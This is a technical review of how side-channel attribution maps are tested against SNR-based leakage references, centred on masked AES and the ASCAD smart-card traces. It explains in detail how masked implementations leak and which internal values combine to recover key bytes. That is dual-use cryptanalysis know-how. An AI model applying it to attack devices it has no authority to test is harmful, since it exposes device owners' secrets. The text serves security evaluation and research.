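# Testing neural network attribution methods against known leakage points in side-channel traces

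## Power traces, leakage points and attribution maps

An attribution map is a list of scores, one for each input of a neural network, meant to show how much each input mattered to the network's output. For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and researchers usually draw the map as bright patches over the picture. Many methods can compute such maps, and choosing between them is hard because people rarely know independently which inputs the network relied on. If the map for a picture of a dog highlights the grass, the method may have failed, or the network may have learned to associate grass with dogs.

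Recordings of a chip's power use offer a partial solution. A chip that encrypts data draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the values it handles, and someone who records the power use can sometimes work out the secret key. Specialists call this side-channel analysis, because the information escapes by a physical route that the chip's designers never intended. The values follow from a published algorithm, so an experimenter who knows the key can calculate them and use ordinary statistics to find the instants at which the recording depends on them. Neural networks can also learn to predict those values from the recordings. The experimenter can then compare a network's attribution map with a list of informative instants that was obtained without the network.

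Researchers mostly make this comparison for practical purposes. *LEAX* (Lei and Wressnegger, 2025), for instance, uses attribution to show hardware designers which moments of a computation leak, so that they can change the instructions responsible. Such work provides evidence about the attribution methods as a by-product.

### Why power use depends on data

A digital chip represents data as voltages on very small wires, and changing a wire from 0 to 1 means charging it up. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the power that this switching consumes in CMOS, the most common chip technology, as

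P = C · V² · p · f

where C is the electrical capacitance being charged, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and p the probability that a wire goes from 0 to 1. The first three are properties of the device. The last depends on the data. The currents also produce an electromagnetic field that varies with the data, so a small coil held near the chip can replace a probe on the power line.

Two rough models relate the data a chip handles to its measured power use. In the Hamming weight model, power use varies with the number of ones in the value the chip is handling. In the Hamming distance model, it varies with the number of bits that change when one value overwrites another. Both models count every bit equally, but in real chips the bits' contributions to power use are only approximately equal.

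A trace is a recording of a device's power use or radiation over time, stored as a list of numbers called samples. To record power use, an experimenter can put a small resistor in the chip's supply line and measure the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) shows a trace of about three milliseconds from a smart card, taken at 100 million measurements per second, in which the ten rounds of an AES encryption are visible to the naked eye.

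AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the cipher that nearly all of this research uses, and only its first two steps matter here. The cipher takes 16 bytes of input, the plaintext, and combines each byte p with one byte k of the secret key by exclusive-or (written ⊕), an operation that flips the bits of p wherever k has a one. It then replaces each resulting byte by another, using a fixed public table called the S-box. The output of this lookup is

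z = S(p ⊕ k)

The S-box output z depends on only one plaintext byte p and one key byte k. The S-box is invertible, so anyone who knows p can compute k from z, or z from k. This makes z a convenient value to look for in a trace.

Kocher and colleagues measured how much a single bit affects a smart card's power consumption. They recorded 4,000 encryptions of random plaintexts under one known key and examined the power measurements at the moment the card computes the first S-box output. On a scale from 0 to 255, these measurements had a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10.66. They then sorted the traces by the last bit of the S-box output, which they could calculate because they knew the key. Traces where the bit was 1 had a mean of 116.9 and a standard deviation of 10.7, while traces where it was 0 had a mean of 121.9 and a standard deviation of 9.7. The two distributions overlap so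 much that one measurement reveals little about the bit, but the difference is clear over thousands of traces.

Repeating the same comparison at every sample gives a curve that is flat almost everywhere. It spikes where the card first computes the bit and again where the card processes the bit later in the first round. It has no spikes in the second round, because by then the cipher has mixed the bit with many others. A leakage point, also called a point of interest, is a sample whose value depends statistically on the secret or on an internal value from which the secret can be derived. Leakage points are few, and each corresponds to an operation the chip was performing at that moment.

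### Training a network on a device whose key is known

The networks learn from a device that the experimenter controls. *SoK* (Picek, Perin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of deep learning in this field, describes two kinds of experimenter. An attacker obtains a copy of the target device and practises on it. A security evaluator tests products for certification, works closely with the manufacturer and knows some of the device's secrets in advance. Both work in two stages, profiling and attack, which correspond to training and testing in machine learning.

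During profiling, the experimenter records many encryptions with known plaintexts and keys, calculates z for each, and labels the trace with that value. The network takes the samples of one trace as input and returns 256 probabilities, one for each possible value of z. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct label shrinks. Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database* that labelling the traces with the key byte itself is a poor choice, because the network would then have to learn the inverse of the S-box as well as the physical leakage, although the experimenter already knows the S-box.

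Older statistical methods usually required an analyst to pick out the points of interest and model only those. A deep network takes in the whole stretch of trace and learns during training which samples to use. The field is interested in attribution partly because nobody has chosen those samples in advance. As Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) explain in *It's Not Just a Phase*, a network that recovers the key is evidence of exploitable leakage, but its success does not show which leakage it exploits or how, so the evaluator can tell the manufacturer little beyond a pass or a fail.

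Even a successful network is seldom right about a single trace. Karayalçin and colleagues note that physical noise can leave its accuracy only marginally above random guessing, so experimenters judge it on many traces together. Because the plaintext is known, each candidate key byte k implies one value of z for each trace. For each candidate, the experimenter adds up the log probabilities that the network gave to these values across all the traces, then sorts the 256 candidates by their totals. The correct candidate's position in this list is the key rank. Lei and Wressnegger count from 0, so a rank of 0 means the correct byte came first, and a network that had learned nothing would average about 127.5. Key rank is useful for testing attribution because an experimenter can remove some samples, compute the rank again and see whether the network has become worse.

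### The signal-to-noise ratio

To find leakage points without a network, analysts compute a statistic separately at each sample. *The Side-channel Metrics Cheat Sheet*, by Papagiannopoulos, Glamočanin, Azouaoui and co-authors (2023), surveys the many statistics available. Most comparisons with attribution maps use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Google's technical documentation page *Signal to Noise Ratio* traces the use of SNR in this field to a 2004 paper by Mangard on hardware countermeasures.

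Let X_t be the measurement at sample t, and let Z be the internal value of interest. Then

SNR(t) = Var(E[X_t | Z]) / E[Var(X_t | Z)]

To compute the signal-to-noise ratio at sample t, the experimenter sorts the traces into classes by the value of Z, 256 classes for a byte, and calculates the average and variance of the measurements in each class. The numerator is the variance of the class averages, which measures how much the average measurement changes with Z. The denominator is the average of the variances within the classes, or the variation that remains when Z is fixed. If Z has no effect on the average measurement at t, all the class averages are equal and the ratio is zero.

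The smart card example has two classes, with means of 116.9 and 121.9. Each mean is 2.5 from their midpoint, so the numerator of the SNR is 2.5², or 6.25. The denominator is the average of the variances within the classes, which are about 114.5 and 94.1, so it is 104.3. The SNR of that one bit is therefore about 0.06.

Suppose that on an idealised chip, the measurement at some sample equals the number of ones in the byte Z, plus noise with a variance of 8. Each bit of a random byte is 0 or 1 with equal chance and so has a variance of 1/4, and eight independent bits together have a variance of 8 × 1/4 = 2. The class averages follow the number of ones exactly, so the numerator of the SNR is 2. Within a class the number of ones is fixed and only the noise varies, so the denominator is 8, and the SNR is 2/8 = 0.25. At a sample where the chip is processing something unrelated to Z, the SNR is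 zero. Plotted over the whole trace, the SNR is a flat line with peaks at the leakage points, and an attribution map can be compared with this curve.

### Masking

Manufacturers protect their chips against leakage with two families of defences, hiding and masking. Hiding adds noise or random delays to make the signal harder to find. Masking changes what the chip computes so that it never handles Z directly. For every encryption, the chip draws a random byte M, called the mask, and works with M and the masked byte Z ⊕ M instead. These two bytes are the shares of Z. Combining them with another exclusive-or recovers Z, but either one alone is uniformly random and reveals nothing about Z.

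With masking, the idealised chip handles M at one sample and Z ⊕ M at another. Both samples have unit slope and noise variance 8, as before. When the traces are sorted by Z, the mask is still random within each class, so the masked byte at the second sample is also random and has an average of 4 ones. All 256 class averages are therefore identical, so the numerator and the SNR of the secret are both zero. Sorting the same traces by the masked byte gives a numerator of 2, a denominator of 8 and an SNR of 0.25, as in the earlier calculation. Sorting by M gives the same SNR at the sample where the chip handles M.

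The peaks are therefore still present, but seeing them requires knowing the mask value in every trace. Outsiders do not know these values, and often the person evaluating the chip does not either. Lei and Wressnegger point out that even an analyst who controls the key of a copied device cannot compute this SNR directly, because the chip generates its masks internally. A research dataset whose creators recorded the masks, such as Benadjila and colleagues' ASCAD recordings, makes a check possible. The SNR curves of the known shares then serve as the SNR reference against which an experimenter judges the attribution map.

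The two samples together still contain information about the secret. A standard way to extract it is to subtract each sample's average and multiply the results. The corresponding bits of the two shares are equal where a bit of Z is 0 and opposite where it is 1, so each zero bit of Z adds 1/4 to the average product and each one bit subtracts 1/4. For a byte with h ones, the average product is therefore 2 − h/2. First-order leakage is visible in a single sample, while second-order leakage appears only when two samples are combined, usually one for each share.

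The second-order signal is much weaker. The average product has a variance of 0.5 across the classes, and the variance within them is 99.5, so the SNR is about 0.005, a fiftieth of the value for the unprotected chip.

| Measurement | SNR when sorted by the secret Z | SNR when sorted by the mask M | SNR when sorted by the masked byte Z ⊕ M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample where an unprotected chip handles Z | 0.25 | no mask | no mask |
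| Sample where a masked chip handles M | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sample where a masked chip handles Z ⊕ M | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Product of the two masked samples, averages removed | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst without the masks could in principle compute this product for every pair of samples and look for a peak, but a trace of 1,000 samples has 499,500 pairs, and the signal in each is weak. A neural network faces a similar task. Its labels are values of Z, and as Karayalçin and colleagues point out, it often has to learn to combine the shares without seeing the value of either one, even during training. When it succeeds, it must have found informative samples that the SNR of Z does not show. Masked chips are therefore the more demanding test of an attribution map.

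Masking can also fail in ways that create first-order leakage. If the chip writes the masked byte into a register that still holds the mask, the number of bits that change is the number of ones in M ⊕ (Z ⊕ M) = Z. The Hamming distance model then predicts a peak for the unmasked secret. Lei and Wressnegger give this as an example of a mistake a designer could fix once they know the leakage point.

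### What the ratio misses

SNR compares class means, so it misses any dependence that doesn't change them. On the smart card, the two classes differed in mean and also slightly in spread, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 9.7. The SNR formula combines the two spreads into one denominator. If the means had been equal, the SNR would have been zero, even though the difference in spread would still have carried some information about the bit.

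Masking can produce a pure case of this. Suppose a chip handles both shares at the same moment, so that a single sample records the number of ones in M plus the number of ones in Z ⊕ M. The average is 8 whatever Z is, but the variance before noise is 8 minus the number of ones in Z. If every bit of Z is 1, the shares are exact opposites and their ones always add up to 8, whereas if every bit is 0, the shares are identical and the total ranges from 0 to 16. A network could learn to use this difference in variance, even though the SNR of Z at that sample is zero.

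The SNR also depends on which value the analyst chooses as Z. A chip handles many internal values during an encryption, and a sample may leak one that the analyst did not sort by. For example, the curve for the S-box output can be flat at a point where the S-box input leaks under its own mask. A flat stretch of an SNR reference means only that the averages there do not vary detectably with any of the tested values, so the stretch may still contain information.

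If the chip inserts delays of random length, the same operation falls on different samples in different traces, and the peak spreads out, but some network designs tolerate these shifts quite well.

A plotted SNR is an estimate from a limited number of traces. Class averages vary slightly by chance, so the estimate is above zero even where nothing leaks. With 50,000 traces in 256 classes, there are about 195 traces per class, and chance alone raises the curve to roughly 1/195, or 0.005, the same size as the second-order signal in the example above. A comparison therefore needs a threshold for how high a peak must be to count as leakage. Des Noes (2024), in *Distribution of Signal to Noise Ratio and Application to Leakage Detection*, derived the probability distribution of the ratio for small SNRs and many traces per class, and used it to set such a threshold. Without one, the boundary between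 leaking and non-leaking samples is partly subjective.

### What an attribution map contains

In the side-channel setting, an attribution map gives each sample in a trace a score, which is an estimate of how much that sample matters to the network's output. Lei and Wressnegger write the map as a function that takes a trace and a class and returns one relevance value per sample. Because the map depends on the class, a network with 256 outputs has 256 maps for each trace, and the map for the correct value of Z may not resemble the map for a wrong one.

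Some methods compute the scores from the inside, by following the network's weights or derivatives back from the output to the input. Others treat the network as a closed box, change the input and watch what happens. *The Query Channel* (2026) sets out the general form of the closed-box approach. Let x be the original input, b a neutral baseline, and m a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep. The altered input is

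x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. (The list m is often called a mask as well, but has nothing to do with the masks that protect a chip.) The experimenter runs the network on x′ for many choices of m and then fits a simple formula to the outputs, a constant plus one coefficient for each input kept. Those coefficients are the attribution map. Occlusion is the plainest relative of this procedure: replace one sample or a short run of samples by the neutral value, and record how much the output changes.

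The baseline is usually zero or an average over the dataset, and the choice can matter a good deal for traces. On Kocher and colleagues' smart card, the measurements averaged 120 with a standard deviation of about 10.7, so a sample set to zero would be about eleven standard deviations below the mean, far from anything in the training data. The change in the network's output might then reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the sample is. The average over all traces is a safer baseline, and it is the same as zero if the experimenter has already shifted every sample to have an average of zero.

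Masked chips add a difficulty unrelated to the baseline. In the two-share example, the network needs both samples. Replacing either one with its average leaves the network with only one share, a random byte that carries no information about Z. Occluding one sample at a time therefore gives each sample full credit for the prediction, whereas a formula that adds up separate contributions has to divide the credit between them. Neither result is wrong, but the peak heights mean different things, so a score that compares them with an SNR curve will treat the methods differently.

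A single trace is a poor basis for an attribution map because it carries so little information. Lei and Wressnegger found that maps of individual traces varied drastically from one to the next. Researchers therefore tend to combine maps over many traces, and the result depends on how they combine them.

### Three questions behind one comparison

An attribution map and an SNR reference describe different things, so a mismatch between them does not necessarily mean the map is wrong. It helps to ask separately where the secret leaks, which of the leaking samples a given network uses, and which other samples it uses.

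The chip and the measuring equipment determine where the secret leaks, whether or not a network is trained. Of the three questions, an SNR reference addresses only this one, within the limits just described.

Two networks trained on the same traces may use different leaking samples and still reach the same key rank. A chip may handle the same mask at several moments, for example when it loads, copies and applies the value, so the SNR reference has several peaks for one share. A network needs only one good peak per share, although using several would help average out the noise. If an attribution map is blank at a tall SNR peak, the method may have missed a sample that the network depends on, or the network may not use that sample. The SNR curve is the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to intervene to distinguish them, for instance by removing the sample and measuring the key rank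 again.

A network may also use samples that carry no information about the secret. Sometimes this is a defect, because the network has learned accidental patterns in its training traces that do not help on new ones. But a sample can be useful without leaking. If a disturbance in the power supply affects two neighbouring samples and only one of them leaks, the network can use the other to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. A map that gives it a high score describes the network correctly, but a comparison with the SNR reference counts that score as an error.

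## The ASCAD recordings: which leakage points are known and which were missed

Computing an SNR reference for a masked chip requires the masks and a list of internal values to test. ASCAD, a public collection of traces from a masked AES implementation, includes the masks, but its users had to choose the values themselves. The list they usually used was incomplete for about four years.

ASCAD stands for ANSSI SCA Database, where SCA means side-channel analysis. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, produced it with the research organisation CEA. In the notes to *ASCAD* (2018), the online repository that holds the files, they describe their aim as a shared benchmark like MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that machine learning researchers have long used to compare classifiers. According to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025), ASCAD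 has been the main benchmark for deep learning in this field since 2018.

### The device and its two sets of traces

The traces come from a smart card with an ATMega8515, a simple 8-bit microcontroller. The card runs a masked AES program that ANSSI wrote. ANSSI published the source code, so anyone can read which values the program handles and in what order. The card's hardware countermeasures were off, so masking was the only protection. These recordings use version 1 of the program, and a later version has stronger protection.

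ANSSI recorded two sets of traces. In the fixed-key set, every encryption uses the same key and only the plaintext changes. This set has 50,000 training traces and 10,000 test traces. Benadjila and colleagues chose the training size after finding by experiment that about 50,000 traces were enough for their network to identify the key byte from fewer than 1,000 test traces. The variable-key set has 200,000 training traces and 100,000 test traces, and two thirds of its encryptions use a random key.

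A full trace in the fixed-key set has 100,000 samples, but the version that nearly everyone uses keeps only 700, from 45,400 to 46,099, when the chip processes the third byte of the AES input. The variable-key version keeps 1,400 samples. Benadjila and colleagues located the 700-sample window with SNR curves, and they mention in a footnote that they left out some of the peaks. An attribution map for ASCAD therefore covers less than one per cent of the original recording, all of it already selected as informative, so a method can do well here without having to find a few leakage points among 100,000 samples.

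The third byte is the usual target because the first two are unprotected. ANSSI set the masks for those two bytes to zero in every encryption to test the set-up. In *An Enhanced Convolutional Neural Network in Side-Channel Attacks and Its Visualization*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2020) give the two unprotected S-box operations as their reason for choosing the third byte.

The documentation is inconsistent about what the probe measured. Benadjila and colleagues and the 2018 repository notes describe the fixed-key traces as electromagnetic. A later version of the notes, *ATMEGA AES v1*, refers to power consumption instead, and so does *ASCAD ATMega 8515 variable key*, the entry for the variable-key set on the French government's data portal, data.gouv.fr. The SNR calculation is the same either way, since it needs only a number per sample and a known internal value per trace.

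Those internal values come from the metadata that ASCAD stores with each trace: the plaintext, the key, the ciphertext and 16 mask bytes. Fourteen of the mask bytes are the individual masks of bytes 3 to 16, and all the bytes share the other two. The training labels are the third byte's S-box outputs z and do not involve the masks.

### How the program avoids handling the S-box output

The program must obtain the S-box output without ever holding z, or the S-box input p ⊕ k, in the clear. It does so with the two shared masks, r_in for the input of the S-box and r_out for its output. In place of the public table S, the chip uses an altered table

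T(x) = S(x ⊕ r_in) ⊕ r_out

The chip first computes the masked input p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in and then looks it up in T. The two copies of r_in cancel in the formula for T, so the result is S(p ⊕ k) ⊕ r_out, which is z masked by r_out. The third byte also has its own mask, r, and the program also handles z as z ⊕ r.

With the published masks, anyone can calculate each of these masked values for every trace and plot its SNR.

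All 16 bytes of one encryption share the masks r_in and r_out. A sample recorded while the chip works on a neighbouring byte can therefore reveal something about r_out, which also helps with the third byte.

### The original analysis: two pairs

Benadjila and colleagues first computed the SNR of the unmasked z to confirm that the third byte has no first-order leakage, then looked for the shares. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original analysis broke the second-order leakage down into two pairs of internal values, each of which is visible to a first-order statistic. Benadjila and colleagues discuss two masked forms of the S-box output, z ⊕ r_out and z ⊕ r, which are paired with the masks r_out and r respectively.

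An additional experiment confirmed that one of these values, z ⊕ r_out, leaks strongly in the 700 samples. Benadjila and colleagues relabelled the traces with z ⊕ r_out instead of z, so that their network no longer had to combine two shares. With the same design, the network then picked the right value for 2.8% of traces, about seven times the rate of random guessing among 256 values, and four traces were enough to identify the key byte.

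However, the experiment cannot show that the list is complete, because success with one value does not rule out leakage from others that the chip handles in the same stretch. Both pairs also describe z after the table lookup. Before the lookup, the chip handles the masked input p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in, which can also reveal the secret.

### The eight values in use since 2022

A first version of the article had appeared in January 2018 as *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, 2018). In 2022 Egger and colleagues went back to the recordings and found further internal values that contribute to the leakage. Gammell and colleagues build their reference from this revised analysis, which has eight values. In the table, s stands for a masked byte from elsewhere in the encryption, namely the S-box output of byte 12 under that byte's own mask. (Gammell and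 colleagues count bytes from 0, so they call the target byte 2 and the other one byte 11.)

| Internal value | Description | What else is needed to work out z |
|---|---|---|
| r_in | shared mask for the S-box input | p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in |
| p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in | masked S-box input | r_in |
| r_out | shared mask for the S-box output | z ⊕ r_out |
| z ⊕ r_out | S-box output under the shared mask | r_out |
| r | the third byte's own mask | z ⊕ r |
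| z ⊕ r | S-box output under the byte's own mask | r |
| S(s ⊕ r_in) ⊕ r_out | entry of the altered table T at position s | r_in, r_out and s ⊕ z ⊕ r_out |
| s ⊕ z ⊕ r_out | the other byte combined with the masked output | r_in, r_out and S(s ⊕ r_in) ⊕ r_out |

The first six values form three pairs, and each pair gives the secret for the same reason. Exclusive-or undoes itself: b ⊕ b is zero for any byte b, so

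a ⊕ b ⊕ b = a

Suppose z is 10110010 and the mask r_out is 01101100. The chip then handles z ⊕ r_out = 11011110, which looks random to anyone who doesn't know the mask. XORing that value with the mask flips the same bits back and returns z. The pair z ⊕ r and r works the same way.

Recovering z from the input pair takes one more step than from the output pairs. Combining p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in with r_in gives p ⊕ k, which a person can easily look up in the public S-box to get z. A network that relies on the input pair has to learn the S-box from its training traces, because its labels are S-box outputs. The results on the variable-key traces, discussed below, suggest that this extra difficulty does not necessarily make training favour the output pairs, so an analyst should not ignore the input pair.

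The last two values in the table are harder to place. Neither gives z when combined with just one other value on the list. Together with both shared masks, they do. Starting from S(s ⊕ r_in) ⊕ r_out, one removes r_out, reverses the S-box and removes r_in, which leaves s. Then

(s ⊕ z ⊕ r_out) ⊕ s ⊕ r_out = z

This route needs four values, each of which reaches the network through noisy measurements, so it is probably a much weaker source of information than any of the pairs. Gammell and colleagues note that both values have a strong first-order effect on the measurements, but rightly say only that they "might contribute to leakage".

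The eighth value is the exclusive-or of two masked bytes, s and z ⊕ r_out, so it may arise when one of those bytes replaces the other somewhere in the chip. Under the Hamming distance model, such a replacement can make a measurement depend on the value even if no instruction in the program computes it.

To turn the list into a reference, Gammell and colleagues calculate all eight values for each test trace, compute an SNR curve for each value and average the eight curves. Weak leakage points are easier to miss in the fixed-key reference because its test set is smaller. Its 10,000 traces give about 39 for each of the 256 classes, so chance alone lifts each curve to roughly 1/39, or 0.026. The variable-key set has 100,000 test traces, which lowers the chance level to about 0.0026. Averaging the curves makes the chance level steadier but does not lower it, and a sample that leaks only one of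 the eight values has its peak reduced to about an eighth of its height.

Egger and colleagues used a statistic called CPOI instead of SNR, which Gammell and colleagues used. The two teams' plots are similar, which is some evidence that the peaks don't depend on the choice of statistic. Both teams tested the same values, so comparing their plots can't test the choice of values.

### The other bytes

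Nearly all work on ASCAD concerns the third byte. Egger and colleagues examined all 16 and found leakage in some of them that a protected implementation should not have. Some bytes had first-order leakage, and others had univariate second-order leakage, meaning that a single sample depends on both shares at once.

For a byte with first-order leakage, a reference built only from masks and masked values is incomplete, because the unmasked z also has SNR peaks. A network can use those peaks without combining any shares, so its attribution map could be correct even if it is blank wherever the shares leak.

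With univariate second-order leakage, the share-based reference marks the leaking sample but does not show that this sample is sufficient by itself. On the idealised chip from the previous section, which has a noise variance of 8, one sample might record the total number of ones in both shares. Sorting the traces by the mask gives class averages with a variance of 2. The other share adds another 2 to the noise variance within each class, so the SNR is 2/10, or 0.2, and the reference marks the sample. A reader who assumes that a network always needs two separate samples would then wrongly suspect an attribution map with only one peak.

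Egger and colleagues also trained the same network design on different bytes and got different results, although the chip performs identical operations on them. An attribution method's results on the third byte may therefore not carry over to the fourth, even on the same card. Egger and colleagues suggested using the other bytes to test how robust a machine learning approach is, and recommended the variable-key set for future work because the fixed-key set is easier for networks.

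### What the missing values did to the comparison

If a network finds the secret through the input pair alone, an attribution method that describes it perfectly will produce a map with peaks where the chip handles r_in and p ⊕ k ⊕ r_in. When the map is scored against the original two pairs, those peaks count as false alarms except where they coincide with a listed value, and the lack of peaks at r_out and z ⊕ r_out looks like misses. The false alarms become correct detections under the revised list.

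Gammell and colleagues concluded that, on the variable-key traces, the map from the strongest older attribution method they tested was mainly sensitive to the input pair. If the two original pairs had been used as the reference, much of what this map got right would have looked like error.

The correction can also count against an attribution map. Before 2022, a map that matched every peak of the two output pairs would have seemed complete. With more values on the list of known leaks, the same map has gaps that need explaining.

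It is hard to say how many published judgements the missing values affected, because most researchers before Gammell and colleagues compared maps with reference curves by eye, which left few scores to recompute. Some of the missing values also leak at about the same time as listed ones, so researchers may have accepted a peak as correct when the network was using an unlisted value.

There may be more than eight leaking values. Gammell and colleagues call their averaged curve an "oracle" for convenience but warn that it is not genuine ground truth, because it ignores any exploitable value that analysts have not identified in advance. They describe such analysis as error-prone and see networks as a useful complement, since a network may detect leakage from sources nobody thought to test. This seems right, but it makes it harder to score attribution maps against the curve. If a map marks a sample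 where all eight curves are flat, the mark may be a mistake or evidence of a ninth value.

The source code of the ASCAD program is public, so an analyst can investigate a marked sample by looking for another value that the chip handles at that point, calculating it from the published masks and plotting its SNR. A peak at the sample would show that the value leaks there, though not that the network uses it. The absence of a peak would be inconclusive, because the analyst may have tried the wrong value.

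### References taken from the design

An SNR reference identifies samples, but someone then has to work out what the chip was doing at those moments. Google's SCALD (Side-Channel Attack Leak Detector) connects the attribution map to the code by combining attribution with dynamic execution, which follows the program as it runs. Its developers demonstrated it on TinyAES, a small software implementation of AES, running on an STM32F4 microcontroller. They report that it accurately traces the leakage an attack exploits to the CPU instructions and lines of code responsible. An engineer can then check whether those lines handle secret data, without computing an SNR curve for a list of chosen values.

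In *Deep Learning Gradient Visualization-Based Pre-Silicon Side-Channel Leakage Location*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study circuits that have been designed but not yet manufactured. They train networks to predict the secret from such a circuit, then use gradient visualisation, which measures how sensitive a network is to each input, to locate leaking components in the netlist, the list of the circuit's parts and the connections between them. They tested the method on an unprotected design, one whose masks have little randomness and one with provably secure masking, and report that it outperformed traditional location methods on the masked designs.

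Both projects aim to help designers fix leaks. A design is useful for checking attribution because it records what the chip is supposed to do at each step, even if no analyst thought to test the value involved. It does not record how strongly each step affects a measurement, so a line of code may handle a share without leaving a usable trace in the recording. Source code can also fail to show leakage like that suggested by the eighth ASCAD value, where two harmless-looking values interact in the hardware and the measurement depends on the difference between them.

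## The first attribution maps compared with SNR, 2018 to 2020

Researchers were drawing attribution maps for side-channel networks several years before Egger and colleagues extended the list of leaking values in ASCAD. They typically trained a network, plotted its map beside an SNR curve and checked, usually by eye, whether the peaks were in the same places. Numerical scores for the same methods came later, so the early results are mainly useful for understanding what the methods compute and why people expected them to work. They give little evidence of how accurate the methods are.

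### Gradient Visualization

Gradient Visualization measures how strongly a network's error reacts to a small change in one sample. The method dates from a December 2018 preprint, *Gradient Visualization for General Characterization in Profiling Attacks* (Masure, Dumas and Prouff, 2018), and Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2019) presented it under the same title at a conference in Darmstadt the following April. The idea came from image recognition.

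Let F(x) be the list of probabilities that the trained network returns for a trace x, and F(x)[z] the probability it gives to the correct value z. The loss for that trace is the cross-entropy,

ℓ(x, z) = −log F(x)[z]

The attribution map is the average absolute derivative of this loss with respect to each sample t, taken over N traces:

GV(t) = (1/N) · Σ_i |∂ℓ(x_i, z_i) / ∂x_i[t]|

To compute it, the experimenter first trains the network and then fixes its weights. The experimenter passes one trace through the network and calculates the loss from the output probabilities and the known label z. Back-propagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, then works backwards from the loss through the layers, multiplying derivatives. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, but here the experimenter continues the calculation to the input and keeps one derivative per sample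 of the trace. The experimenter takes the absolute values, repeats the procedure for the other traces, and averages the results. This takes little extra computation, because training already requires most of the same calculation.

One could also differentiate the probability of the correct value instead of the loss. The two are closely related:

∂ℓ/∂x[t] = −(1 / F(x)[z]) · ∂F(x)[z]/∂x[t]

Masure and colleagues treat the derivatives of the loss and of the output probability F(x)[z] as equivalent. On a single trace they are, because the factor 1/F(x)[z] is the same for every sample and doesn't change the shape of the map. But the factor varies between traces, so an average of loss derivatives gives more weight to traces on which the network assigned the correct value a low probability.

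### Why the gradient should find leakage points

The theoretical argument concerns a perfect model, F*, which returns the true probability of every value of Z given the trace. It rests on two assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that there is a small set of samples t_1, …, t_C, far fewer than the trace contains, such that

Pr[Z | X] = Pr[Z | X[t_1], …, X[t_C]]

The second assumption, regularity, is that F* is differentiable everywhere. Slightly changing a sample outside the sparse set does not affect the true probabilities, so the derivative with respect to that sample is zero, whereas a small change to a sample in the set should alter the probability of at least one value of Z. The non-zero entries of the gradient therefore identify the samples in the set.

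Both assumptions are reasonable for traces. Sparsity holds because a chip handles the relevant values at only a few moments, and regularity holds if measurements within each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a common model in this field.

A small example shows how the argument works with masking. Suppose the secret is one bit, and its two shares leak at samples 1 and 2, each measured as 0 or 1 plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Write u_1 and u_2 for the two measurements minus one half. The perfect model is then

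Pr[Z = 0 | x] = 1/2 + 1/2 · tanh(u_1/2) · tanh(u_2/2)

and its derivative with respect to sample 1 is

1/4 · (1 − tanh²(u_1/2)) · tanh(u_2/2)

No other sample appears in the formula, so every other derivative is zero. The derivatives are non-zero at both leakage points, where the SNR of Z would be zero. The sign of the derivative at sample 1 depends on whether sample 2 is above or below its midpoint. Over many traces the positive and negative derivatives would cancel, so the method removes the signs before averaging.

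Sparsity also assumes that the samples that do not leak add nothing once the samples in the set are known. This is stronger than assuming that each of them is independent of the secret. A suppressor variable is independent of the secret, but a perfect model can use it to cancel noise in a leaking sample, so it belongs in the set and has a non-zero derivative. Masure and colleagues treat the set as the points of interest, which further assumes that no sample outside those points carries information about the noise in a leaking one. A point of interest can also fall outside the set. If one sample is merely a noisier copy of another, it leaks, but a perfect model's output does not depend on it, so its derivative is zero.

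Even for a perfect model, the gradient marks the samples that contribute to the best possible prediction, which are not always the samples where the SNR peaks.

A trained network is only an approximation of F*. In their talk, Masure and colleagues cited a 1990 theorem by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White that a large enough network can approximate both a function and its derivatives arbitrarily closely. Training may not find such a network, however. It also rewards accurate outputs, which do not guarantee accurate derivatives. If a network's output differed from the true probability only by a ripple of 0.001 · sin(1000x), the error would never exceed 0.001, yet the slope could be wrong by as much as 1.

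A trained network can also use only some of the leaking samples or memorise chance patterns in its training traces. Its gradient may then accurately reflect which samples the network uses but be a poor guide to where the chip leaks.

Gradients were no longer considered the best method for photographs by this time, so Masure and colleagues had to justify using them, and they again cited sparsity. In a photograph, the evidence for a class is spread over many pixels, so changing any one of them may barely affect the output, even in an important region. In a trace, the evidence is in a few samples, so changing any one of those should have a visible effect.

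### Simulated traces, then ASCAD

In the first tests, Masure and colleagues used simulated traces of 100 samples and a four-bit secret. One, two or three samples each carried a share of the secret, as the number of 1 bits in the share plus Gaussian noise. The remaining samples were random values with the same distribution but no relation to the secret. A small network with one hidden layer learned to predict the secret, and its average gradient peaked at the samples carrying the shares, which were sample 5 with one share, samples 5 and 44 with two, and samples 5, 44 and 80 with three.

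This worked even with a weak network. Guessing a four-bit value at random gives a loss of 4 bits, and with two shares the trained network's loss was about 3.94. The case with three shares needed 409,600 traces instead of 25,600, as well as less noise. These simulations are the cleanest evidence in the early work because the correct answer was known from the design of the data, not inferred from another statistic. However, they are easy in one respect, since the decoys were not meant to help the network estimate noise.

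On ASCAD, Masure and colleagues used the training traces of the fixed-key set. They trained convolutional networks, which slide short lists of weights, called filters, along the trace and so can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. They divided the traces into five parts, trained five times, holding back a different part each time, and averaged the five resulting maps.

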